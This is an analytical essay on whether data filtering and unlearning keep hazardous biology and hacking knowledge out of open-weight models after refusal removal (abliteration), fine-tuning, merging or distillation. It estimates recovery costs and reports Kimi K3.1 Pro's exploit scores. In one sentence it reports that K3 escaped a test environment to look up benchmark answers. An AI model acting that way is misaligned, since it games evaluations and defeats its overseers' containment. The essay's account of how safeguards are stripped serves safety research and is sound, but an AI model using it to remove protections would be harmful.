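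Training for legitimate work builds the same habits. In Moonshot's own demonstration, K3.1 Pro taught a simulated human body to walk over 167 missions. When changing the rewards failed to fix the arm movements, it ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. On Agent Arena's measure of how reliably a model runs commands, K3.1 Pro scored 7.9 percent above the average model, while K3 had scored 4.5 percent below it. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to hack, it failed mostly because of poor work habits, such as giving up on a promising approach too early. Fixing those habits seems to have made K3.1 Pro better at hacking. Its exploit score rose from 33.3 to 81 percent even though Moonshot had taken the security tasks out of its training.

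That rise is the best evidence in this case that hacking is mostly a skill and that general training can supply it. But the rise could also be explained by the filter missing a lot of security material, which is mixed into ordinary programming text. A discussion of a software update may explain the flaw that the update fixes, and a lesson on memory management has to explain what happens when a programmer gets it wrong. Moonshot's figures can't show how much of the rise came from such material and how much came from skill learned through ordinary coding.

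A stricter filter would have to remove more of what programmers need. A model trained without material on operating systems, memory management, debugging and network protocols would probably be bad at hacking, and it would also be useless to the people who maintain operating systems. Filtering out virology hurts virologists in a similar way, but there are few of them, whereas coding is one of the main things people buy these models for.

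Some hacking knowledge is factual, such as the details of a known flaw or a published technique for defeating a particular protection, and filtering may work better on it. But K3.1 Pro can search the web, and scored 92.1 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A model good at both programming and searching can look up most of the facts a filter withheld.

This weakens the proposal where it matters most to people who customize models. A company could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on its own code, for ordinary reasons, and end up with a model that is better at hacking. Nobody has published a test of this on K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot's extra training was much the same thing on a larger scale. Someone who wanted the hacking skill back could also train the model on exploit tasks, the practice it is missing. These tasks suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can check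 the results, and ExploitBench is public. The attacker would need expensive hardware for a model this large, but wouldn't need to gather specialist texts.

### Behind the frontier, wherever it is

Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets its aim of remaining behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The published scores on two public tests are consistent with this claim.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
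|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 |

In July, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro appears to have reached in November about the level that the best closed models had in the summer, though the comparison is rough because the testers ran the models under different conditions. The Decoder reports that the UK institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

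OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the best open models. Moonshot's standard is the best model of any kind, which is usually more permissive because closed models are ahead, and it rises as they improve. Help Net Security reported in December that both Astra models took control of the hardened network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders and a configuration error that helped the attackers, so a well-guarded company might fare better. Still, an open model that matched the Astra models without surpassing them would now meet Moonshot's aim.

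The comparison also leaves out who can use the ability. OpenAI can police how people use Astra, but Moonshot can't do that for downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro. An open model can therefore be less capable than the best closed models and still give criminals more practical help. That is why the UK institute called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

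The removals look more useful when Kimi K3.1 Pro is compared only with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest open rival listed, on Moonshot's exploit test. The unfiltered version scored higher than DeepSeek's model, while the released version scored lower. If the scores are right, the release gave little help on this kind of task to an attacker who already had access to DeepSeek's model. But if the test has 21 tasks, DeepSeek's model solved only one more than the released version and one fewer than the unfiltered version. It also has no score on the public tests.

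### A safeguard or good publicity

The announcement is easy to read cynically. Moonshot removed a small part of a skill that it had just greatly increased, measured the result on its own private test and put out a statement about restraint. It was about to release a very capable hacking model for anyone to download, and it had reasons to want to look careful to both the US and Chinese governments. Constantin notes that the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. According to The Indian Express, the week before the launch China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, along with restrictions on tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

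But a pure publicity exercise would probably have left out the 81 percent. Moonshot published a number that shows how little the removals achieved, next to one that shows DeepSeek's model doing better. OpenAI gave no such pair of scores for gpt-oss. Maier calls Moonshot's a rare with-and-without comparison and suggests that people ask other developers for the same, but also finds the cut "more modest than the framing suggests". That seems fair. The removals may well have made the model slightly worse at hacking, and Moonshot was fairly open about how small the effect was, but a score of 81 percent on real software flaws is no basis for treating the released weights as safe. O'Brien now thinks filtering is insufficient for open weights even in biology, and would have even less reason to rely on it for hacking.

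Moonshot sees benefits as well as danger in the hacking skill of open models. It argues that open weights let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that this kind of ability should spread gradually. In July, closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in and open ones did not, which supports the first claim. A small hospital with 20-year-old software and no security team might benefit a good deal from a model that can read the code and find security flaws.

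The argument is hard to reconcile with the removals, because defenders use much the same skills as attackers. In ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), Moonshot concedes that K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models. Ideally, a developer would remove the ability to exploit flaws and keep the ability to find and repair them. Moonshot's test gives the model a hint about the flaw and scores only the exploit, so it doesn't show whether the removals hurt defenders less than attackers. The two abilities are also hard to separate, since defenders often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. Time may matter more than skill, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while the hospital has to find its flaws, fix them and install the fixes without shutting anything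 down.

Nine days earlier, on October 15, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open with a different kind of protection, which it reports as extra safety training. Training a model to refuse to help with attacks leaves it more useful to defenders than removing security data does, and can stop casual misuse by people who run the model unmodified. But unless Meta also filtered the data, someone who removes Muse Spark Open's refusals gets all of its hacking ability. Based on Moonshot's figures, someone who does the same to K3.1 Pro gets about nine tenths of the unfiltered model's hacking ability.

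## Rewriting the values of a model that lacks the knowledge

After any edit, a model's knowledge comes from its old weights, the customizer's training text, or another model whose weights were merged in or whose answers were used for training. An honest customizer's edit can therefore restore hazardous knowledge only if one of these sources contains it.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal makes this more precise. Let $Y$ be a hazardous fact, such as the result of an experiment, $\theta$ the weights before the edit and $D$ everything the customizer brings to it. The edited weights $\theta'$ are the output of a calculation on $\theta$, $D$ and some random numbers, and a calculation can't create information about an experiment. So

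$$I(\theta';\,Y) \le I(\theta;\,Y) + I(D;\,Y \mid \theta)$$

The first term on the right is what the model had already stored about the fact, and the second is what the customizer's material adds. If both are zero, fine-tuning will not make the model produce the fact. The first term is rarely zero, because filters miss documents and some hazardous facts follow from general science.

Suppressing knowledge instead of filtering it leaves the first term large, so an edit that adds nothing can still bring the fact out.

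The table applies this reasoning to five common changes. The entries are predictions, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Change | What it adds | If the developer filtered the data | If the developer suppressed the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | almost nothing | stays ignorant | depends on the method of suppression |
| Fine-tuning on political or religious writing | opinions, style, some history | stays ignorant, unless the writing covers the subject | may recover |
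| Fine-tuning on biomedical text | whatever the text contains | learns about that much | may recover more than the text contains |
| Merging with another model | part of what the other model learned | depends on the other model | recovers at least partly if the other model is the original |
| Distilling from an unfiltered model | whatever the answers contain | depends on the questions | depends on the questions, and may recover anyway |

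### Merging and distilling

Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, usually ones that people fine-tuned from the same original. It needs no further training. *MeMo* (2026), which uses merging to pool knowledge from separate collections of text, gives a simple recipe. If $\varphi_0$ is the shared original and $\tau_i$ is the change that fine-tuning made to copy $i$, then

$$\varphi_{\text{merged}} = \varphi_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

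where each $\lambda_i$ sets how much of that change to include. Suppose that $\varphi_0$ is a filtered model. If every $\tau_i$ comes from fiction or sermons, the sum contains no virology. But if one of the copies came from a laboratory that had trained it on virology papers, some of that knowledge may come too, and the person doing the merging may know nothing about the copy except its name on a download page.

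It is hard to predict how much knowledge merging will transfer. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025), a study of image models, reports that merging preserves knowledge the models share but can degrade knowledge that only one of them has. It also describes earlier work in which researchers used merging to make language models forget. A merged model might therefore gain only parts of the laboratory's virology knowledge.

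The obvious danger for an unlearned model is merging it with its original. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a common practice of combining a fine-tuned model with its original to recover general skills that the fine-tuning damaged. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning that also damages skills, so a network administrator might try this to recover the ordinary computer security knowledge that RMU removed. If $\tau$ is the change that RMU made to the original weights $\varphi_0$, an equal mixture is $\varphi_0 + \tau/2$, which contains only half the change. An attacker who has the original gains nothing from the mixture, but other people might download it believing that it was still safe.

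Lee and colleagues used distillation to produce a model without hazardous knowledge, but customizers often use it to make a small model reason more like a large one. If the large model is unfiltered, it can pass hazardous knowledge to the small one when someone asks it the relevant questions. A hundred thousand answers about contract law will teach the small model very little virology, but a general set of several million answers, which nobody will have read in full, probably includes some microbiology.

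### A publisher with its own moral outlook

Suppose a religious publisher wants a model that answers from within its own tradition. It fine-tunes a filtered model on scripture, sermons and its clergy's answers to a few thousand questions. O'Brien and colleagues list "aligning with a particular set of principles" among the behaviours that don't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, the publisher needs only examples of the outlook it wants, and those examples don't need to mention how to culture a pathogen.

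Some political and religious writing does come close to the removed subject. A movement that blames a laboratory for the COVID pandemic may have published long discussions of coronavirus experiments, with extracts from the papers. Fine-tuning on these would add some virology, though probably in a garbled form. A customizer could easily check for such text. Before O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on quiz questions from other subjects, they screened the quizzes with their list of biology terms and removed any documents it flagged. The publisher could do the same with its sermons and would lose very little text.

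An apocalyptic sect could follow the same steps and get a model that praised the end of the world but still couldn't explain how to cause it with a virus. Removing the knowledge is most valuable in a case like this, because the sect's training would probably remove any refusals.

If the publisher had started from a circuit-broken model instead, training it on sermons might have restored the hazardous knowledge, as training on encyclopedia articles did in experiments by O'Brien's team.

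### A novelist who wants no refusals

A novelist who is tired of refusals will probably use abliteration. This edit extracts only a single direction from its list of harmful questions, which is far too little information to teach a filtered model virology.

The edited model may give the novelist confident but wrong answers about the missing subject. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, answering without refusals, wrote that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer can train a filtered model to decline questions about the missing subject, but abliteration would probably remove that behavior too. Such errors hardly matter in a thriller, but they would matter if the novelist later asked the same model for advice about a rash.

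If the developer had used unlearning instead, the result would depend on the direction in which it pushed the activations. RMU uses a random one. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction $u$ is very unlikely to line up with the direction $v$ of any given concept:

$$P\big(|u \cdot v| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

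O'Brien and colleagues' models have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance of an overlap greater than 0.1 is at most about one in 390 million. Erasing the refusal direction should therefore barely change RMU's direction, and the knowledge may well stay hidden until someone fine-tunes the model.

Dang and colleagues also steered hazardous text toward meaningful directions, including refusal. This sounds like an improvement, since a polite refusal is better than gibberish. But their method adds the direction $\hat r$ to the original activation $h$, so training aims for $h + c\,\hat r$. If a user then abliterates the model along the same direction, the formula gives

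$$(h + c\,\hat r) - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}(h + c\,\hat r) = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

The added part cancels, so the result is the same as abliterating the original, knowledgeable model. Real training only approximates its target, and the user's refusal direction would differ somewhat from the developer's, so some of the suppression might survive. Still, a developer who uses the refusal direction to suppress virology knowledge is relying on a direction that thousands of people already know how to erase.

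### A laboratory that needs the missing subject

A virology laboratory needs the material that the developer removed. Much of the hazardous knowledge is also ordinary professional knowledge, so a laboratory that fine-tunes a filtered model on enough relevant papers will restore some of it. An attacker would use much the same training text.

Legitimate users would need as much training as attackers to restore the missing knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi made medical text take 20 times as much training to relearn, the increase applied to hospitals too. A hospital could easily manage the resulting total of about two million tokens. But a defence strong enough to stop a well-funded attacker would also stop nearly every university department.

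Retraining may not fully restore the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a subject can be less effective than including that subject in pretraining, and O'Brien's filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after two passes through the WMDP papers. A laboratory that paid to retrain a filtered model might therefore still get better results from an unfiltered open model.

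A laboratory could try to restore only part of the subject. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that traces a model's abilities back to individual training tokens. In one example, researchers fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of them from the WMDP papers. They then removed the tenth of the tokens that the software rated most influential for biosecurity knowledge and trained again. The model's loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth. The model therefore learns much of its biosecurity knowledge from a fairly small part of the text. A laboratory could in principle leave out the most hazardous part, but the example doesn't show whether that part can be separated from what a vaccine researcher needs.

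For some work, the laboratory could put its papers in the prompt instead of changing the weights, unless the developer had combined filtering with circuit breaking.

The laboratory could instead ask the developer for a version that still has the sensitive knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues' method can produce in the same training run. The laboratory would avoid the retraining, but it would have to convince the developer that it could be trusted, and it couldn't publish the weights. It would therefore lose much of the freedom that made an open model attractive.

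If the laboratory published its retrained model, as the biology start-up does in METR's example, the original developer's filter would protect only against people who didn't know about that model.

### The missing experiment

The proposal is meant to serve customers like the publisher and the novelist, but the prediction that their models would still lack hazardous knowledge after their values are rewritten is mostly an inference. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes a filtered language model's values and then measures its hazardous knowledge, at least in the main research literature on filtering and unlearning.

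Several experiments come close to testing this. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models as assistants before testing them, some on general multiple-choice questions and others on ordinary chat. After the multiple-choice training, the filtered models still scored around chance on the two medical exams. So this basic customization didn't restore the medical knowledge, but it also wasn't meant to change the models' values. When Rathi and Radford later trained the chat models to refuse health questions, they measured how often the models refused but didn't report giving them the exams again.

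Dang and colleagues steered Zephyr toward truthfulness and removed hazardous knowledge in the same round of unlearning. Its score on WMDP's biology and hacking questions fell from 54.4 to 28.2 percent. But a customizer would change the model's outlook later, with different data, and may undo the developer's work.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and hundreds of people have since abliterated the model (edited its weights to stop it refusing), which is half of the missing experiment. But OpenAI hasn't released a version trained on unfiltered data, so testing the abliterated copies couldn't show what the filtering contributed or whether abliteration weakened its effect.

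O'Brien and colleagues have published suitable models, including an unfiltered one, two filtered ones and versions with circuit breaking. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train all the models into assistants in the same way, including refusals, and apply RMU to an extra copy of the unfiltered one.
2. Make several customized copies of each. Abliterate one, and fine-tune others on writing from opposed political or religious traditions. Fine-tune one on encyclopedia text and another on the WMDP papers, for comparison.
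3. Check that the customization worked, by asking people to judge the models' answers to moral and political questions without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Test every copy on WMDP with the answer options hidden, and on open questions that experts mark.
5. Fine-tune the customized copies on the WMDP papers and measure how quickly they learn.

The last step matters because a political fine-tune could leave the score at chance and still make the subject easier for an attacker to reteach. A single test straight after the customization would not detect this.

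The hidden-option test has 1,076 questions. For a model guessing among four answers, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1076}} \approx 2.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The unfiltered model scored about 12 points above the strongly filtered one, so the test should detect the return of a third of the lost knowledge but could miss the return of a tenth. A pair of larger models would give a clearer result because filtering would remove more knowledge, but someone would have to pay to pretrain them.

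The fine-tuning would be inexpensive, since most people change a model's values with far less text than O'Brien's team used in its long runs. If the filtered models stayed at chance while the circuit-broken ones recovered, the publisher and the novelist would have direct evidence instead of an argument based on encyclopedia articles. If fine-tuning on political writing raised the filtered models' scores, the filter probably missed more hazardous material than expected.

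### Harms that need no rare knowledge

Even a perfect filter would address only some of the harm that people can do with these models. O'Brien and colleagues tested their distinction between knowledge and propensities on small models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to make a model safer from the start of its training.

Maini and colleagues scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. The harms included fraud, harassment, disinformation and hacking. They trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of this text, then trained each version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All the versions then refused almost every harmful request, so the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tried the harmful requests again.

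| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (percent) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With milder harmful text added back, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6 |
| With examples of refusals added as well | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0 |

Filtering alone made the model slightly more compliant, but adding text about harm and how to respond to it made the model much less compliant. Maini and colleagues lowered the compliance rate to 8.4 percent with the full method, which also tags harmful passages during pretraining. As the model writes, software can discard the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that tag, but anyone who runs an open model can leave this step out.

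The result with mathematics problems matters to anyone who customizes a model, because a teacher who fine-tunes an ordinary model on schoolwork may end up with one that will help write a scam. Values that a developer builds into pretraining seem to survive such accidents better, but Maini and colleagues didn't test whether they survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. Filtering alone offers little protection when someone does make that attempt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with harmful examples. They also tried training the models to answer harmful requests with subtly wrong instructions, and this largely failed too.

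This is a rough sorting of harms by how much specialist knowledge they require. It is based mostly on judgement, since few researchers have measured this.

| Harm | What it mainly takes | Could missing knowledge prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | fluent writing and details about the victim | hardly at all |
| Written sexual abuse material | fluent writing | hardly at all |
| Fraud | a believable story and patience | only schemes that depend on inside knowledge, such as how a bank checks payments |
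| Mass persuasion | many claims about familiar subjects | hardly at all |
| Chemical weapons and explosives | specialist facts and a lot of ordinary chemistry | partly |
| Biological weapons | experimental results and laboratory technique | more than for the others |

Serious hacking belongs near the middle, because it depends more on programming skill than on rare facts. To prevent harassment this way, a developer would have to remove insults and threats from the training data, and that would take out most novels and much historical writing. The model would also become worse at recognizing abuse for moderators and victims who might want that help.

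The best recent evidence is on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the subjects and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth experiment, a model and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7.

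The advantage seems to come from making more claims. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when a partner had made things up.

Persuasion would therefore be hard to filter out. The claims were about ordinary public policy, so a developer would have to remove politics, economics and much of the news. Even that might not be enough, because a model that lacks the facts can invent them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested large closed models, so we can only infer that a filtered open model would be equally persuasive, and a small one might well be less persuasive. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers reached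 again five to ten months later.

A model's values and refusals still matter for harms such as fraud and harassment. If the novelist publishes the abliterated model, it will also write threatening letters and imitate a victim's grandson. Removing the model's knowledge of virology doesn't protect the people who receive those messages. Laws against fraud and harassment still apply to whoever sends the messages, but they don't change what the model will write.

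Keeping everyone from changing a model's values also has a drawback. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that control persuasive models could skew public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A party or church that can change an open model's values can use it to argue for its own positions without a company's permission. But a campaign can also use that freedom to produce false claims faster than anyone can check them.

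A customizer can reduce the damage by changing the values and then restoring some of the refusals. Maini and colleagues have published their refusal examples and moral lessons, and the novelist could fine-tune the abliterated model on the parts about fraud and harassment before sharing it. This would take care, because training on refusals can also bring back the ones the novelist disliked. The next person to download the model could remove all the refusals again.

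## What recovery and removal cost across the cases

One filtered language model still trailed its unfiltered counterpart after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while another caught up after two or three steps. The table compares the main cases. The recovery budget is the amount of training an attacker needed before the model met the researchers' own definition of recovery.

| Case | Removed | Parameters | Cost to other abilities | Recovery budget | What counted as recovery |
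|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | biology close to weapons research | 6.9 billion | 1.7 points on MMLU | more than 305 million tokens | the unfiltered model's WMDP score (not reached) |
| RMU on Llama 3.1 8B | the same biology | 8 billion | in similar models, 1 to 2 points on MMLU and most virology | 23 steps | 60 percent on WMDP biology |
| Shilov and colleagues, SGTM | biology | 254 million | a little general ability, much more medicine and chemistry | 92 million tokens | the unfiltered model's loss on biology text |
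| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | medicine | 1.03 billion | some biology | 0.10 million tokens | the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | medicine | 1.03 billion | slightly more biology | 2.09 million tokens | the same |
| Maiwald and colleagues | viral proteins and close relatives | 3 billion | almost none on other proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins |
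| Wei and colleagues, Evo 2 | viruses of animals, plants and fungi | 7 billion | unknown | 50 steps | predicting a held-back species as well as harmless DNA |
| gpt-oss-120b | weapons-related text | 117 billion | unknown | unknown | no published test |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | security text and tasks | 2.8 trillion | unknown | unknown | no published test |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. The table roughly supports this, except in subjects close to the filtered ones. The effect on gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro is unknown because neither developer published general performance scores for an unfiltered version.

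### From tokens to computing time

A token count isn't a price, because each token costs more to train on when the model is larger. A common estimate of the operations in a training run with $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion such operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. With the token count rounded to 300 million, the long attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model therefore takes

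$$\frac{6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8})}{0.4 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14})} \approx \frac{1.2 \times 10^{19}}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 31{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or roughly nine hours on one card. The next table repeats the calculation for the other cases with a token count. These figures are arithmetic, not measurements from the papers.

| Attack | Operations | Time on one H100 |
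|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi's document filter | $6 \times 10^{14}$ | 2 seconds |
| DETER | $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ | half a minute |
| SGTM | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 6 minutes |
| O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 9 hours, without full recovery |
| 3-billion-parameter protein model | $1.4$ to $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 10 to 17 hours |

Nine hours is only a lower bound on the time needed to restore the lost performance of O'Brien and colleagues' model. Maiwald and colleagues overstate the attack's success by describing it as if it had restored that performance. Their price of about $50 assumes that the 17 hours on two cards reported by O'Brien's team covered all four of its runs. The nine-hour figure supports that reading, because a quarter of 34 card-hours is 8.5. If the 17 hours covered only one run, the price would be about $170. Either way, the attack takes far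 less computing time than the roughly 15,600 card-hours O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model.

### Why the results disagree

Model size explains only a small part of the difference between two seconds and nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues' model has about seven times as many parameters as Glarou and Jaggi's, but the attack on it used 3,000 times as much text.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the researchers defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned only the filtered model on PubMed, so it learned the style of journal articles along with the medicine, and style alone may have closed much of the gap with the unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had already trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, so their filtered model gained no such advantage. Reversing their ordinary filter took 85 million tokens, about 850 times as many as reversing Glarou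 and Jaggi's, in a model a quarter of the size. O'Brien and colleagues used a test of facts, on which imitating a journal's style helps little.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and suggest that removing a whole field of science gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. Evo 2, which quickly learned a held-back virus from its close relatives, fits this pattern. But broad removal doesn't always make recovery difficult. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training text to exclude medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein, yet both kinds of model recovered the missing knowledge with little effort.

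The budget also depends on the attacker's material, since expert-chosen papers restored more of O'Brien and colleagues' removed biology than a classifier's selection did.

Even for a single model, the cost of recovery depends on which viruses the researchers test. The $14 to $15 that Maiwald and colleagues report for their 650-million-parameter model is the cost of recovering its predictions for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Its predictions for pathogens on official control lists, which matter most for security, took about a third as much compute to recover, so the reported figure overstates the cost of recovering them.

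There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a fixed price. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) models training as a process that turns data into weights. If a filter removes all the harmful data $D_H$, the final weights $\Theta$ contain no information about that particular data:

$$I(D_H;\,\Theta) = 0$$

But the thoroughness of the filter doesn't determine how quickly the model will learn the subject later. Harmless text may have taught it most of the background, and the arrangement of its weights also affects how it responds to fine-tuning. The paper demonstrates the effect of the weights by changing two sets of matrices that a model uses to decide which parts of a text to relate to each other. Doubling the numbers in one set and halving those in the other keeps the model's answers the same but changes how later training adjusts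 the weights. A single pass over these matrices made a model slower to fine-tune without removing any more data. A developer therefore has to measure how much training the model needs to relearn the subject.

### What the attacker has to pay for

The computing for these attacks cost between a fraction of a cent and $170, which will not stop anyone able to fine-tune a model. For a subject described in text, finding good material is the bigger obstacle.

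O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting a high-quality set of hazardous documents could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Their own filtering is another indication of the difficulty. Running both stages over all their training text took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, more than 300 times the compute estimated for the attack. They could do it only because experts had already collected papers to base the filter on. The team released its models and code but withheld the documents it had removed, which is a sensible precaution if obtaining good text is the main obstacle to an attack.

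Nobody has shown how much the need for training data would hold an attacker back, and Casper and colleagues call it unclear. They note that a model may resist thousands of training steps and still fail against an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates, which is reasonable for proteins, because most of the sequences are public, but would be less so for unpublished laboratory methods. Good text matters less for hacking, which a model can learn by practice.

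Expertise matters for judging the result as well as for choosing the text. A beginner who fine-tunes a model on a poor collection may get fluent, confident answers and be unable to tell which are wrong. A virologist could choose better papers and catch the errors, but probably needs the model least. The barrier is therefore highest for the people a chatbot might help most. This is the best argument for filtering in these results, though it rests on an untested assumption about how hard good data is to get. AI agents that can search the literature and run the fine-tuning would weaken the argument.

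### Whether larger models cost more to restore

If recovery took much more compute as models grew, filtering would become more effective without any new invention. Maiwald and colleagues found that the compute needed to restore a protein model rose steadily with size. Their figures imply that the 150-million-parameter model needed about 0.3 billion tokens, the 650-million-parameter model about 1 billion, and the 3-billion-parameter model between 0.8 and 1.3 billion. The largest model may therefore have needed no more tokens than the middle one, in which case the increase in compute between them would come entirely from having more weights to update for each token.

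The pattern differs in the language models, where the attacker needed a smaller share of the pretraining text as models grew. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model took 0.13 million tokens to recover at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. Because larger models were given proportionally more pretraining text, the attack's share of it fell more than tenfold. With DETER, the attacker needed 0.39 million tokens for the smallest model and 2.09 million for the largest, but the share still fell. Stronger suppression helped up to a point, then mainly damaged general ability. Larger models reached that point at higher strengths.

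The results may disagree partly because Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of pretraining data for every model size. The subjects and tests also differ, so neither pattern reliably predicts what would happen with a model of hundreds of billions of parameters.

The computing would probably still be affordable for a larger model. If a model of 100 billion parameters needed the same 305 million tokens as O'Brien and colleagues' model, the attack would take about 130 H100-hours, or roughly $500 at $4 an hour. It would also require more GPUs and more engineering skill. But a larger model may learn more from each example, which would help the attacker. It may also learn more from whatever the filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need increasingly extensive filtering.

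### When other open models have the knowledge

All these prices assume that the attacker wants to restore the filtered model, but it may be easier to download a different one. On the full WMDP biology test, O'Brien and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3 percent and the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 61.0, while their unfiltered model scored 52.8. An attacker therefore had no reason to spend even $50 restoring the filtered version. Their models were for research, so this doesn't count against the experiment, but a company that released a filtered model of similar ability would protect very little.

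Whether this objection defeats filtering depends on whether the new model would have led the open models. Let $u$ be the hazardous ability the model would have had without filtering, $f$ the ability an attacker can get from the filtered version, including by retraining it, and $b$ the ability of the best other open model. The filter reduces what an attacker can download by

$$\max\big(0,\; u - \max(f, b)\big)$$

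Suppose that $u$ is 80, $f$ is 50 and $b$ is 70. The attacker uses the other model, so the filter takes away 10 points ($80 - 70$) instead of 30 ($80 - 50$). If $u$ were 65, the filter would take away nothing. If $u$ were still 80 but the attacker could cheaply retrain the filtered model to 78, the filter would take away only 2 points.

In Moonshot's exploit test, the removals lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but they lowered the best score available to an attacker by only 4.8 points because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored the released version of Kimi.

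The benefit of filtering also ends once another developer releases an equally capable unfiltered model, because nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b alone gets more than three million downloads a month. Filtering can keep new hazardous knowledge out of open models for a while, but it can't remove what is already available. It helps most when the leading developer and its closest competitors all do it.

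Even if a filtered model were the most capable available, an attacker could ask an older, unfiltered model for the missing facts and put its answers in the filtered model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used supplied abstracts well, so this might work if the older model's answers were accurate. None of the experiments here tested it.

The objection is weaker as a reason not to filter, because O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1 percent to the computing for a training run. A developer might reasonably use such a filter even for a small or temporary benefit, as long as the developer doesn't present it as a reason to skip other precautions.

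### What a developer would have to show

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which suggest what evidence a developer should have before relying on a model's lack of hazardous knowledge. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so these cautions come from people who helped make the case for filtering.

A developer would first have to show that the filter caught the subject throughout the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used English web text, but a commercial model may also learn from images, video and dozens of other languages, which makes this harder to show. The developer would also have to report how much data it removed, since Casper and colleagues say that filters are hard to compare when such details are missing. Finally, it would need evidence that the model can't assemble the dangerous ability from harmless text, and nobody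 yet has a theory that predicts when a model will do this.

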